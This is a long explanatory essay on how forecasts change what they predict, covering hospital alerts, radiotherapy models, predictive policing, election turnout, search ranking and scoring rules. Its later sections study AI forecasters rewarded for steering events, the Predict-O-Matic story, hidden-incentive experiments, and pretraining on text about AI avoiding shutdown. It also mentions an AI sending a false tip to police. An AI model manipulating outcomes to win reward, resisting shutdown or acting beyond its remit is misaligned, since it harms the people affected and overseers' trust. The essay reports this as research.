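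However, these forecasts are bad for the patients. About 300 out of 1,000 deteriorate. If the software had forecast 40% for everyone, it would have issued an alert for every patient, and only about 200 would have deteriorated, assuming staff could respond to every alert. The forecasts would have been about 20 percentage points too high, but about 100 more patients would have stayed well.

Perdomo proves that when forecasts affect outcomes, a calibrated forecaster can be far less accurate than an uncalibrated one. In his example, the true probability is always one percentage point closer to 50% than the forecast, except that a forecast of exactly 50% produces 51%. A calibrated forecaster mixes forecasts at and just above 50%, which are no more informative than guessing. Its average squared error is about 0.25, the worst possible in this setting. A forecaster that always announced 0% would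 have an error of only 0.01, because the event would happen 1% of the time.

Good calibration therefore doesn't show that a forecast was harmless. If newspapers gave each of 1,000 banks like the one above a 10% chance of a run, about 100 would suffer one. If the forecast were 90%, about 900 would. Both sets of forecasts would be perfectly calibrated, so an inspector who compared forecasts with outcomes would approve both. The inspector might conclude, as Perdomo points out, that the forecaster was just very good and had no influence. To measure the influence, the inspector would need comparable cases in which nobody acted on the forecast.

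The method needs many similar cases, so it offers little help with a one-off event such as a particular war. It also assumes that forecasts affect outcomes but not the information used to make them. That assumption fails if, for example, loan applicants change their spending to get a better score.

Retraining for accuracy can even lead to the worst available outcome. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (Góis, Mofakhami et al., 2025) models a group that avoids a shared disaster only if enough members contribute to preventing it. Suppose a group of ten needs five contributors, and everyone trusts a public forecast of who will contribute. If the forecast names exactly five people, those five contribute because each sees that their contribution is essential. If it names seven, nobody contributes because everyone expects enough others to do so. The retrained model then forecasts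 no contributors, and the forecast comes true because each person now thinks contributing would be useless. The paper proves that retraining leads to too few contributors with high probability when everyone is in one group and fully trusts the forecast, even though a forecast of exactly five would have been just as accurate.

### Mistakes that a correct forecast hides

Most criticism of self-fulfilling forecasts concerns the harm they cause, such as a loan applicant's default. In *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, King and Mertens ask what is wrong with them apart from their results. They define a self-fulfilling prophecy as a prediction that someone finds credible enough to use, and whose use brings about the predicted outcome. Unlike Merton, they don't require the prediction to start out false, because a forecast can bring about an event that something else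 would have caused anyway.

They object to self-fulfilling forecasts mainly because these hide errors. They imagine a city whose crime-prediction software has a bug that makes its predictions essentially random. One police captain sends extra patrols to the predicted hotspots. The extra officers record more crime there, so the predictions seem right even if the amount of crime hasn't changed. Another captain keeps the number of patrols the same and only rotates the officers who cover the hotspots. Her crime figures don't match the predictions, which gives her a reason to look for a fault.

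King and Mertens call the problem in the first precinct "errors without error signals". Checking predictions against outcomes is normally a responsible way to test software, but here it makes the captain more confident in random numbers. If the developers also train the next version on her crime figures, the software will learn from patterns its own predictions created.

Responsibility is also hard to assign. The developers can say they only made a prediction, and the captain can say she only relied on one. King and Mertens trace this to what they call a process mistake, treating something as independent of one's own actions when it isn't. The mistake is easier to make when the people who build a model are not the ones who use it.

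Even people who understand the feedback can't always tell from the outcome whether a prediction was accurate. If doctors predict a poor outcome for a patient in a coma and withdraw life support for that reason, the patient dies and the prediction comes true. The doctors may have decided well, but the death is no evidence that the test behind the prediction was accurate. King and Mertens argue from examples like these and don't measure how common the problem is. Where practical, they recommend a controlled study that includes cases in which nobody uses the prediction. This is a stricter test than comparing predictions with past records, which is how many predictors are tested.

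### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Merton mentioned the self-defeating forecast only in a footnote, where he called it a "suicidal prophecy". King and Mertens consider it less troubling than the self-fulfilling kind, because people look for a mistake when a prediction turns out false. In their police example, a third captain sends officers away from the predicted hotspots. Police then record less crime there than the software predicted, and the mismatch may lead her to notice her own influence.

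But people can draw the wrong lesson when a forecast doesn't match the outcome. If a flood or epidemic warning leads people to prevent the damage, it looks like a false alarm in the records. Góis and colleagues note that when people's reactions stop a pandemic forecast from coming true, the public may trust later forecasts less. A developer can make the same mistake when retraining a model. On the imaginary ward, records from a period with alerts show that only 20% of the patients deteriorate. A model trained on those records would forecast a 20% risk and stop sending the alerts that had kept the figure low.

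Scoring warnings only by whether they come true therefore penalises the useful ones. An alternative is to forecast what would happen under each possible response. The ward software could report a risk of 40% without extra care and 20% with it, and both figures could be correct whatever the staff decided. The hospital would need evidence about outcomes with and without extra care, and staff would have to read two numbers. Góis and colleagues warn that the public may ignore a forecast if including several scenarios makes it too complicated.

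## How strongly do predictions move events in practice?

The examples of the imaginary bank and ward depend on people reacting strongly to a forecast. Researchers have measured real reactions to hospital alerts, search results and school warnings, and have weaker evidence on elections. The effects vary enormously. Moving a web page down one place in Google's results reduces its clicks by almost half. A study of more than 200,000 Wisconsin students, however, did not establish that years of accurate dropout warnings had helped anyone graduate.

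### An accurate model that harms patients

The Stanford alert seems to have helped because it brought staff to the patients most at risk. Other scores direct care away from patients with the worst outlook because a treatment is scarce or seems futile. For example, doctors use the Manchester score to avoid overtreating people with small cell lung cancer who are unlikely to live long.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) works out when this kind of use does harm. In its main example, a hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of the side effects. It trains a model on old records to predict who will live another six months, and treats only the patients who are predicted to survive that long. Patients with fast-growing tumours usually die sooner, so they no longer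 get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiation, so the hospital has stopped treating the patients who benefited most.

Suppose the hospital has 100 patients with each kind of tumour and used to give them all radiotherapy. Suppose also that radiotherapy raises six-month survival from 20% to 40% for fast-growing tumours but doesn't change it for slow-growing ones.

| | Everyone treated | Only patients with a good forecast treated |
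|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumours: forecast survival | 70% | 70% |
| Slow-growing tumours: actual survival | 70% | 70% |
| Fast-growing tumours: forecast survival | 40% | 40% |
| Fast-growing tumours: actual survival | 40% | 20% |
| Ranking score (0.5 is guesswork, 1 is perfect) | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The ranking score is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. After the change, 20 more patients die within six months, yet the score improves because the two groups now differ more. A hospital that monitored only this score would conclude the model was working well.

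In this example, a calibration check would reveal a problem, since the model forecasts 40% survival for a group in which only 20% survive. But good calibration doesn't show that a model is useful either. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both on the old records and after doctors start using it, its use has changed no group's outcomes. Either the doctors treat everyone as before, or they changed treatment only where it makes no difference. A model that improves care must therefore lose some calibration, just as a warning that prevents harm looks like a false alarm. Its ranking score can also fall, and the hospital might then withdraw a model that was saving lives.

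These results come from proofs and simulations, not patient records. They assume that the model uses a single yes-or-no feature and that the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one. Under those assumptions, the simulations produced harmful models without unusually strong treatments, and in some the ranking score rose by more than 0.1. Such harm is therefore possible in principle, but how often it occurs in hospitals is unknown.

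*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a similar hypothetical case involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival, which excludes some people who have had stem-cell transplants. Their survival may then get worse. If the machines later improve enough to help them, the hospital won't find out, because it no longer uses ECMO on patients like them. Like King and Mertens, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a controlled trial that gives the prediction model to only some clinicians, chosen at random.

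### Forecasts and voter turnout

Election forecasts are a different test, because no rule requires readers to act on them. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) studied whether people vote less when one side looks likely to win. In the study, 1,171 people played five rounds of an online game. Each player started with $15, joined a team and could pay $1 to vote for it. Players gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it didn't. Before deciding whether to vote, they saw a randomly chosen projected vote share and probability of winning.

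When the probability was 20 points away from even odds, voting fell by 3.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 5.1). At 40 points away, it fell by 6.9 points (3.6 to 10.2). The projected vote share had no detectable effect.

A survey experiment with 4,151 people suggests a reason for the difference. Participants who read that a candidate would get 55% of the vote expected 56.5% on average. Those who read that the candidate had an 87% chance of winning, which described the same lead, expected 64.6%. Some people seem to mistake a high probability of a narrow win for a prediction of a landslide.

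Neither experiment measured real voting, as Pew Research Center points out. In the survey, about 93% of people said they would vote whatever forecast they saw, which left little room for an effect. The game charged players to vote, but they had less reason to vote than citizens do. Voting made financial sense only if a player had more than a 25% chance of casting the deciding vote.

The election forecaster Nate Silver said that the evidence didn't support the turnout finding. Oleg Urminsky and Lucy Shen also found that probabilities lead people to overestimate the margin, but across four of their studies, with 854 people in all, they found no significant effect on intentions to vote. A sample that size could easily miss an effect of a few points. Urminsky's better argument is that people misjudge the margin least when a race is close, which is when a few missing votes matter most. The statistician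 Andrew Gelman compared the two projects in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020) and concluded that he didn't know whether forecasts could swing an election.

Field experiments suggest that the effects are small. *When Predictions Become News*, an essay on prediction markets, reviews several of them. In one, researchers told some randomly chosen voters before a repeat election for a Massachusetts legislative seat that the previous election, which had ended in a tie, had come down to a single vote. This barely changed turnout. In other large experiments, different poll results changed people's beliefs about how close a race was but hardly changed turnout. In Swiss referendums, well-publicised close polls seem to have raised turnout by a few percentage points. The essay's author discloses consulting income from an investor in Kalshi,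 a prediction market company, but other researchers carried out these studies.

The largest real-world effect that Westwood and colleagues cite comes from French overseas territories, where turnout was 12 percentage points lower when people voted after the release of exit polls. An exit poll leaves much less doubt about the winner than a forecast does, so this is probably about the largest effect a forecast could have.

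Even a small effect could matter in a very close election. In a state with five million voters, if a tenth follow the forecasts and respond as the players did to odds 20 points from even, about 17,000 people would stay at home. If two-thirds of them support the favourite, the favourite would lose about 5,700 votes net, or 0.11% of the total. At 40 points from even, the loss would be about 0.23%. Hillary Clinton, the favourite in 2016, lost Michigan by 0.2%, but she lost Pennsylvania by 0.7%, which this effect alone would not explain. If the field experiments are a better guide than the game, the real losses would be smaller.

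Forecasts may affect traders more quickly than voters. On the night of the 2018 US congressional elections, a flaw in the live forecast on Silver's website, FiveThirtyEight, briefly raised the Republicans' chance of keeping the House of Representatives to 60%. Betting odds on a Republican win then rose above 50%. Yields in the US government bond market, one of the world's largest financial markets, rose by 2 to 4 hundredths of a percentage point before falling back. Westwood and colleagues infer that the forecast caused these moves from their timing and the lack of other American news, so the evidence is suggestive and comes from a single evening.

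Barnfield, Phillips and colleagues (2025) later tested a real forecast in *The Effects of Forecasts on the Accuracy and Precision of Expectations*. They showed 2,934 people The Economist's forecast of the 2022 French presidential election in different formats. The probability format alone raised people's estimates of Emmanuel Macron's first-round vote by nearly 5 percentage points, and projected vote shares alone lowered them by a similar amount. When people saw both, the effects cancelled out, and people became better at naming the candidates who would reach the second round. The study measured expectations, not votes, but it suggests that a publisher can reduce the misunderstanding by giving both figures.

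### Measuring a platform's power to steer people

A search engine's predictions reach people in a more direct way, because ordinary code sorts the pages by predicted relevance, much as on a social-media feed. *Performative Power* (Hardt and colleagues, 2022) proposed a measure of how far the operator of such a system can change what happens to people by changing its output. Let a₀ be what the platform does now, a an alternative from the set A of things it could do, and z the outcome for one of the n people or searches, such as whether a user clicks on a certain page. Performative power is then

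PP = the maximum, over all a in A, of (1/n) Σ E|z(a₀) − z(a)|.

The measure is the largest average change in outcomes that the platform could cause. It would be zero if people clicked only according to fixed preferences, because reordering the results would then change nothing.

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured part of this power without help from the search companies. They built a browser extension that rearranged search results before the user saw them. For each new search, it randomly chose an arrangement, such as swapping the first two results, and applied it in about 40 milliseconds. Over five months, 85 volunteers made about 57,000 clicks, nearly all of them on Google.

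The first result got 43% of clicks in Google's own order and 24% when the extension moved it down one place. Moving it down two places reduced its share by 27 percentage points. Advertisements and shopping boxes increased the effect. On pages with a shopping box, moving the first result down one place and showing ads and boxes together reduced its clicks by 66%, compared with the top position on a page without them.

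On average, whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks. Google's original first choice got more clicks in that position than other pages did, so relevance matters too. But if a developer checked each ranking against the clicks it received, several rankings would look right, much as several forecasts can all be correct for one bank.

The researchers had recruited the volunteers personally, and a click matters much less than a medical treatment or a vote. The result is a lower bound, since the extension tried only a few mild changes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that this kind of bound assumes that one person's result doesn't affect another's. Still, the effect is similar to one the European Commission reported for British users in its case against Google, which it fined €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service.

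A large relative effect can be small in absolute terms. *Performative Power* uses an earlier study of search advertising, in which moving an ad from the second slot to the first raised clicks by 21%, or about 5 additional clicks per 1,000 displays. But over a billion displays, that is almost five million additional clicks.

### Police patrols and school warnings

Two kinds of prediction in public services show that a score's effect depends heavily on what an institution does with it. In predictive policing, as with King and Mertens's first captain, extra patrols add to the recorded crime at the predicted hotspots. If the software keeps learning from those records, a small initial difference can grow. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but the records list 11 past crimes in one and 10 in the other. The software always sends the only patrol to the district with more recorded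 crime, and the patrol records one crime a day wherever it goes. After 100 days, the records list 111 crimes in the first district and still 10 in the second.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and Neville, 2017) proves that a feedback loop in the software can send police back to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rate. Including crimes reported by residents weakens the loop but doesn't remove it. The paper also shows how to change the software's input data so that it learns the true rates. These results come from a mathematical model, not a comparison of real districts with and without the software, so they establish how the loop works but not how much it has changed policing.

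From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System gave each middle-school student a score for the risk of not graduating on time, based on more than 40 pieces of information. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) found that the scores sorted students well. Nearly 97% of the low-risk group graduated on time, compared with 70% of the high-risk group.

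To find out whether the warnings helped, the researchers compared students just on either side of the line between risk categories, as the Stanford study did with its alert. A high-risk label raised the chance of on-time graduation by an estimated 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −2% to 12%, so the warnings may have helped a little or not at all. Randomised trials of similar systems elsewhere also showed little effect. In a one-year trial with 73 schools and about 38,000 students, the warnings slightly reduced chronic absence and had no effect on the other outcomes measured. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results.

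About two-thirds of districts regularly logged in to see the scores, so lack of use doesn't fully explain the result. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the state didn't prescribe how schools should act on the scores or systematically collect data on what they did. Schools may also have learned little from the scores. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues show that facts about a school and its district identify students who need help about as well as the individual scores do. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts, and those schools needed resources more than better predictions.

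Stanford's hospital alert called for an immediate response, while Wisconsin's scores appeared on a website at the start of the school year. That could explain why only the alert had a clear effect. But both estimates are imprecise, and staff can probably prevent a medical emergency in the next few hours more easily than a dropout years later.

### When a model learns from predictions about AI

Language models learn from text that contains many predictions about AI, including stories and research papers in which AI systems deceive people or seize power. Some researchers worry that a model trained on these will behave like the AI systems in them. They call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where "misalignment" means that a model pursues goals its developers don't want.

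Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four versions of a fairly small language model from scratch. One version learned from ordinary web text. A second learned from web text after the researchers removed most text about AI, along with negative portrayals of other intelligent non-human characters. The other two learned from ordinary text plus millions of invented documents, which made up about 1% of the total. In one version's documents AI systems misbehaved, and in the other's they behaved well. The researchers then gave each version thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, such as accepting or avoiding a shutdown. Half of the table's results come from scenarios that the invented documents covered, and half from scenarios they did not.

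| Training text | Misaligned choices, covered scenarios | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The extra documents about misbehaving AI had a modest effect that didn't carry over to new scenarios. Ordinary discussion of AI seems to matter more, since removing it cut misaligned choices by 14 to 18 percentage points. Adding good examples had by far the largest effect, which carried over to new scenarios.

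Developers normally give a model further training before release. After that training, the version with good examples still made misaligned choices only 9% of the time when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, compared with 34% for the version trained on ordinary text. The version trained with the misbehaviour documents now also did better than the ordinary one. The early examples may have made bad behaviour easier for the later training to correct. However, Tice and colleagues also report that adding such documents in some other ways caused a lasting increase in misaligned choices.

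The study gives good evidence that text about AI can influence a model's answers, but weaker evidence that gloomy forecasts make AI dangerous. The model was far smaller than today's leading systems, and it chose between two written options instead of acting. Many of the documents were also close to worked answers for the test, with nearly 2,800 of each kind for every covered scenario. Adding good examples worked better than removing warnings and doesn't require anyone to stop writing about the risks, so it is the more practical step for developers.

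### AI forecasters and their readers

AI systems now also make the kind of forecasts that newspapers print. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) reviews how they compare with people. In 2024, a combination of 12 language models matched a human crowd on 31 yes-or-no questions. By 2025, further training and larger models had narrowed but not closed the gap with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Those comparisons used models at least a year older than current ones, so they don't show whether the gap still exists.

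It is difficult to test a model's forecasts on past events because the model may have read about them in its training data, and telling it to forget what it knows doesn't reproduce real ignorance. Tests on future events avoid this problem. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) had four leading models forecast all 104 matches before they started. Each model searched the web, gave probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, and placed a virtual bet. The models differed in calibration, bet quality and how well they assessed themselves, even where their predictions were alike.

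Accuracy tests don't show how many people act on AI forecasts. Prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability, give some idea of how forecasts reach people. CNN now reports prices from one such market, Kalshi. On another, Polymarket, bets on the 2024 presidential election exceeded $3.5 billion, according to Undark (2026). Yet when Navigator Research (2026) polled 1,000 registered American voters in April, 54% had heard nothing about prediction markets recently.

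AI forecasts may reach the public through these markets. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) lists a test of how well language models forecast and trade using live market data. If such a model traded with real money, its forecast would become part of a price shown on television, and viewers could not tell that an AI had contributed to it.

Election officials worry that long odds on prediction markets could discourage voters or affect fundraising, Fortune (2026) reports, though these are concerns rather than measured effects. The markets may also affect trust. In a survey described in Democracy Docket's *Election officials warn of the casino-ification of voting* (2026), more than a third of likely voters said they would have less confidence in an election whose result differed from the market odds. People might not react as they say they would, but a wrong forecast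 could reduce trust in an election without changing any votes.

### When a prediction does as much as an action

A prediction can affect events as much as an action if something reliably turns it into one. Ordinary code does this for every user of a search page, and the hospital's rule does it in the radiotherapy example, but nothing did it in Wisconsin. The false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police was an action, but it never reached an investigator. Knowing whether a system predicts or acts is therefore not enough to tell how much it will change events.

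Even a prediction that people believe and use may have little effect. According to *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine*, a prediction can fulfil itself only if the outcome is also sensitive to that use. Weather forecasts can't fulfil themselves because using them doesn't change the weather. Low sensitivity may also explain why predictions have small effects on turnout, since most voters already know whom they support and whether they will vote.

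Outcomes that depend on expectations are the most sensitive to forecasts, because one person's reaction can give others a reason to react. In the formula from the coin example, each extra point of forecast raises the true probability by ε points. If the forecaster keeps updating the forecast to match, one point of outside news eventually raises the probability by 1/(1 − ε) points. That is 1.1 points if ε is 0.1, but 10 points if ε is 0.9, as it could be in a bank run. Turnout may reduce the effect of news instead. In the imaginary election, where a published lead kept some of the favourite's supporters at home, ε was −0.5, so one point of news would move the result by only two-thirds of a point.

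*Price as Focal Point* (2026) similarly argues that a market price affects events most when it is public, easy to understand and trusted by outsiders, when changes in it last, and when people are trying to coordinate under uncertainty. The 2018 forecasting error was public and came from a trusted source, but neither the error nor the movement in bond yields lasted.

The number of independent sources also matters, because unrelated errors partly cancel out. If people divide their attention equally among ten independent forecasters, the error in their combined forecast is typically about a third as large as a single forecaster's. Using several AI models may reduce error less than their number suggests if they tend to make the same predictions. A market can also depend on fewer people than it appears to. ACDC's *Gambling on Democracy* (2026) found that ten accounts made 17% of the bets by value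 on the 2026 congressional elections. In a busy market, other traders usually correct a distorted price quickly. In 2012, one trader's large order raised Mitt Romney's price on Intrade from about 41 to 49 cents, but it soon fell back. A market with few traders is much less able to correct a distortion, so a single bettor could set the price that everyone else sees.

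## Does rewarding accuracy teach a predictor to steer events?

A forecast can change events even if the predictor gains nothing from the change. In the bank example, an honest newspaper AI that started from an unlucky number could raise the risk of a run to 90% just by correcting its own errors. A predictor that gained from moving events would be more worrying, because it would get better at moving them as it became more capable. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines a system as having an incentive to do something if doing it can improve the system's score. By that definition, developers who reward only accuracy can unintentionally create an incentive to steer events.

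### How a score rewards honesty

A scoring rule gives a forecaster points based on the forecast and the outcome. The rule is proper if no forecast has a higher expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a lower expected score.

The quadratic score is one strictly proper rule. For a yes-or-no event, it doubles the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, then subtracts the squares of both probabilities. A forecast of 90% earns 2 × 0.9 − (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.98 if the event happens and 2 × 0.1 − 0.82 = −0.62 if it doesn't. The score equals 1 minus twice the squared error, so it ranks forecasts the same way as the widely used Brier score.

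If the forecast is p and the true probability is q, the expected score is

S(p, q) = 1 − 2(p − q)² − 2q(1 − q).

The first penalty is for being wrong about the probability. The second is for the event's own unpredictability, and it is largest when q is 50%. A forecaster who can't influence q can only reduce the first penalty, and does best by reporting p = q. Most work on scoring rules assumes the forecaster has no influence over q, as Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) point out in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. If the forecast does affect q, the forecaster can also reduce the second penalty by moving q towards 0% or 100%.

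### Scoring the bank-run forecasts

If the newspaper announces that a run is certain, the formula for its readers' reactions gives a true probability of a run of 1 − 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 94.6%. A forecast of 100% or 0% scores 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, so the expected score is 0.946 − 0.054 = 0.892. If the newspaper announces that there will be no run, the true probability of a run is 1.5 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 8.1%, and the expected score is 0.919 − 0.081 = 0.838.

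| Forecast of a run | True probability | Penalty for error | Penalty for unpredictability | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.013 | 0.149 | 0.838 |
| 10% (honest) | 10% | 0 | 0.180 | 0.820 |
| 60% (honest) | 60% | 0 | 0.480 | 0.520 |
| 90% (honest) | 90% | 0 | 0.180 | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.006 | 0.102 | 0.892 |

A forecast of 100% scores higher than any other. A forecaster that maximises its expected score will therefore announce that a run is certain, and the bank will almost certainly fail. The announcement overstates the risk by 5.4 points, which lowers the score very little, while the extra certainty about the outcome raises it much more.

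The forecaster announces a run only because these imaginary readers make panic slightly more predictable than calm. With different readers, it might have announced that the bank was safe. In either case, the depositors' interests don't enter the calculation. The self-correcting forecaster settled on 10% if it started below 60%, whereas this one announces a run wherever it starts.

### What a better scoring rule can fix

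Oesterheld and colleagues proved that under every strictly proper scoring rule, not just the quadratic score, a dishonest forecast can score higher than the only honest one. This can happen even when a one-point change in the forecast always moves the true probability by less than a point. They also proved that if the true probability varies smoothly with the forecast, in a way drawn at random from a broad range of possibilities, the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly honest, except perhaps when it gives some outcome a probability of zero.

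How far the best-scoring forecast can be from the true probability depends on how much the forecast influences the event. Suppose a one-point change in the forecast never moves the true probability by more than L points. Under the quadratic score with two outcomes, the best-scoring forecast is then wrong by at most L times its distance from 50%. In the coin example, which reaches this limit, L was 0.25 and the best-scoring forecast was 74%. That is 24 points from 50%, and the true probability was 6 points lower than the forecast. If L were 0.01, the error could not exceed half a point.

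When there are two possible outcomes, a different scoring rule can make the error as small as the designer wants, if the designer knows a limit on the forecast's influence. But any such rule has to punish the same mistake far more heavily at some probabilities than at others, and the imbalance grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. Oesterheld and colleagues compare it to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy when the probability is near two-thirds and a few cents when it is near one-half. A model trained this way might forecast badly at probabilities where the penalties are small.

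Such a rule also leaves the bank in danger. It makes the forecaster almost honest, but 10% and 90% are both honest forecasts here, and the rule generally rewards one more than the other. If it rewards high probabilities more, the forecaster will choose a figure near 90%, and the run will probably happen.

With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error as small as desired. Even with the best rule, the largest possible error shrinks only in proportion to the forecast's influence. Oesterheld and colleagues tested the quadratic score on 948 randomly generated situations with five outcomes. The best-scoring forecast was typically about as far off as one that overstates one outcome's probability by 7 percentage points and understates another's by 7. The situations were simple and the forecaster knew its own influence exactly, so these figures are only a rough guide to how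 large errors could be in practice.

A forecaster can be correct if it forecasts the result of each possible response separately, as the ward software could, but the correct forecast may not score best. In a hospital version of an example from Boeken and colleagues, treatment A works for 50% of patients and treatment B for 25%, and the hospital uses whichever has the higher forecast. If the forecaster is honest, the hospital chooses A, and the average squared error is 0.25. If the forecaster says that A works for only 20%, the hospital chooses B and the error falls to about 0.19, because an event with a 25% chance is easier to predict than one with a 50% chance.

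Half as many patients now recover, yet every forecast that anyone can check is correct, because the false forecast was about treatment A, which nobody receives.

### The Predict-O-Matic and the influence diagram

Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) made the problem familiar to AI safety researchers. It describes a forecasting machine that is supposed only to maximise accuracy. Sempere (2020) quotes several of the story's warnings in *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World*. People vote and trade on the machine's answers, so the answers shape events. One character worries that the machine might favour permanent oppression because it would be "a nice reliable outcome which minimizes prediction error". The second penalty in the quadratic score formula is very small for that outcome.

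The story also suggests how such behaviour could arise without anyone designing it. A cluster of connections inside the machine begins to plan. It sometimes distorts an answer for its own purposes, but the learning algorithm keeps the cluster because it is so useful the rest of the time.

Sempere looked for real cases of these problems. Before Michigan's 2018 Senate race, an unknown pollster published a possibly invented survey that put the musician Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow. On the betting site PredictIt, a share that would pay $1 if Stabenow won fell from 78 cents to as little as 63. A political scientist who had followed the traders' chat room thought one motive was to move the market, which the pollster denied. Forecasters with money at stake may well try to manipulate other people's expectations. Sempere had more trouble finding cases of a prediction system making the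 world more predictable, and asked readers to send in more.

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) diagram the same problem in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*. Each arrow in a causal influence diagram runs from a cause to its effect. For a question-answering system, one arrow runs from the answer to the state of the world, because people read the answer and react. Another runs from the state of the world to the reward, because the reward depends on whether the answer proves correct.

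Everitt and colleagues proved that, leaving aside information it doesn't need, the system can have an incentive to influence anything from which a path of arrows leads to its reward. Here, an arrow from the answer to the state of the world gives the system a means of influencing the world, and an arrow from the state of the world to the reward can give it a motive. For example, a respected system could forecast that a company will go bankrupt within a week, frighten off the company's investors and collect its reward for a correct answer. Designs such as the counterfactual oracle work by removing one of the two arrows at a time.

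A developer can use the diagram to spot a possible problem before training begins, without knowing how readers will react. But the diagram doesn't show how large the incentive is or whether the system will learn to act on it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) notes that a system with little effect on people will probably have no incentive to change them, and that the whole training set-up matters as well as the objective.

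### When training can reward steering

Most developers train forecasting models on past events. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a language model rewarded with the negative Brier score, so smaller errors earned more. It was trained on about 110,000 Polymarket questions with known answers. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) used more than 2,100 settled Polymarket questions and let their model search for evidence published before each question's cut-off date.

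The events in an archive are over before the model makes its forecast, so the forecast can't affect them. A model forecasting a 2024 election from an archive can't change any votes, so it would gain nothing by trying to steer the election. This is true regardless of the scoring rule or how intelligent the model is.

However, developers have a good reason to move away from archives. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* points out that a model may already have learned the answers. In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system that trains models every day on questions about the future. At 20:00 it gives a model typically about 500 questions that should be settled the next day. At 20:30 the next evening it looks up the answers, calculates the rewards and updates the model. Three openly available models became more accurate and better calibrated over successive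 rounds.

This training uses outcomes that haven't happened yet, but it gives the model little chance to steer them. One of the questions is about the next day's temperature in Dallas, and the system only stores the forecasts until the results arrive. If a developer sold the forecasts to traders while training continued, the model's answers to questions about share prices could move the prices that determined its rewards, even though the developer hadn't changed the model, the questions or the scoring rule.

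Even then, much would depend on the learning method, according to Treutlein and Hudson in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*. Ordinary gradient training calculates how the score would have changed if the forecast had been slightly different but the outcome the same. Because this ignores the forecast's effect on the outcome, it moves the model towards an honest forecast, which for the bank would be 10% or 90%, depending on where training started.

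Many reinforcement learning methods instead try different forecasts and repeat the ones that scored well. Across many similar banks, forecasts of 100% would score 0.892 on average and forecasts of 90% would score 0.82, so the model would learn to forecast runs at 100%, even without understanding why this worked. Treutlein and Hudson warn that the same thing can happen if developers train by gradients but then choose between training settings by comparing total scores, because those scores also reflect the forecasts' effects on outcomes.

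Some reinforcement learning methods reduce the problem. Han and colleagues collect several forecasts for each question and grade them all against the same outcome. GRPO, which Afifi and colleagues use, rewards a forecast for scoring better than the model's other attempts at the same question. A more predictable outcome raises all those scores together, so it gives no single forecast an advantage. The protection is incomplete because a forecast could still gain by moving the outcome away from what the other attempts predicted.

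Recommendation systems come closest to meeting all the conditions. Their predictions decide what people see, and people's clicks then become training data. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes this loop and says that developers mainly respond to the resulting changes in the data by retraining the model. Retraining by gradient descent doesn't reward steering. But if a company tries several versions on its users and keeps the one that predicts clicks best, it may select a version that has made its users easier to predict.

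### Experiments on hidden incentives

Krueger and colleagues tested this kind of selection in 2020. They call an incentive "hidden" if a learner behaves as though it weren't there, and they asked whether changing the training method could reveal such an incentive even if the scoring method stayed the same.

In the simplest test, a learner predicted two random numbers, both zero on average, so the most accurate forecast for each was zero. But a forecast above 0.5 for one number made the other constant in the next round, and therefore easy to predict. The learner could thus reduce its later error by accepting a larger one now. With ordinary gradient training, learners almost never did this.

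The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the lowest-scoring fifth with copies of the highest-scoring fifth. Large populations often learned to make the false forecast. A learner that happened to forecast above 0.5 had an easier task in the next round, so it scored well and was copied. These learners consisted of little more than two adjustable numbers and had no representation of themselves or the world, so selection alone can produce steering without anything resembling a plan.

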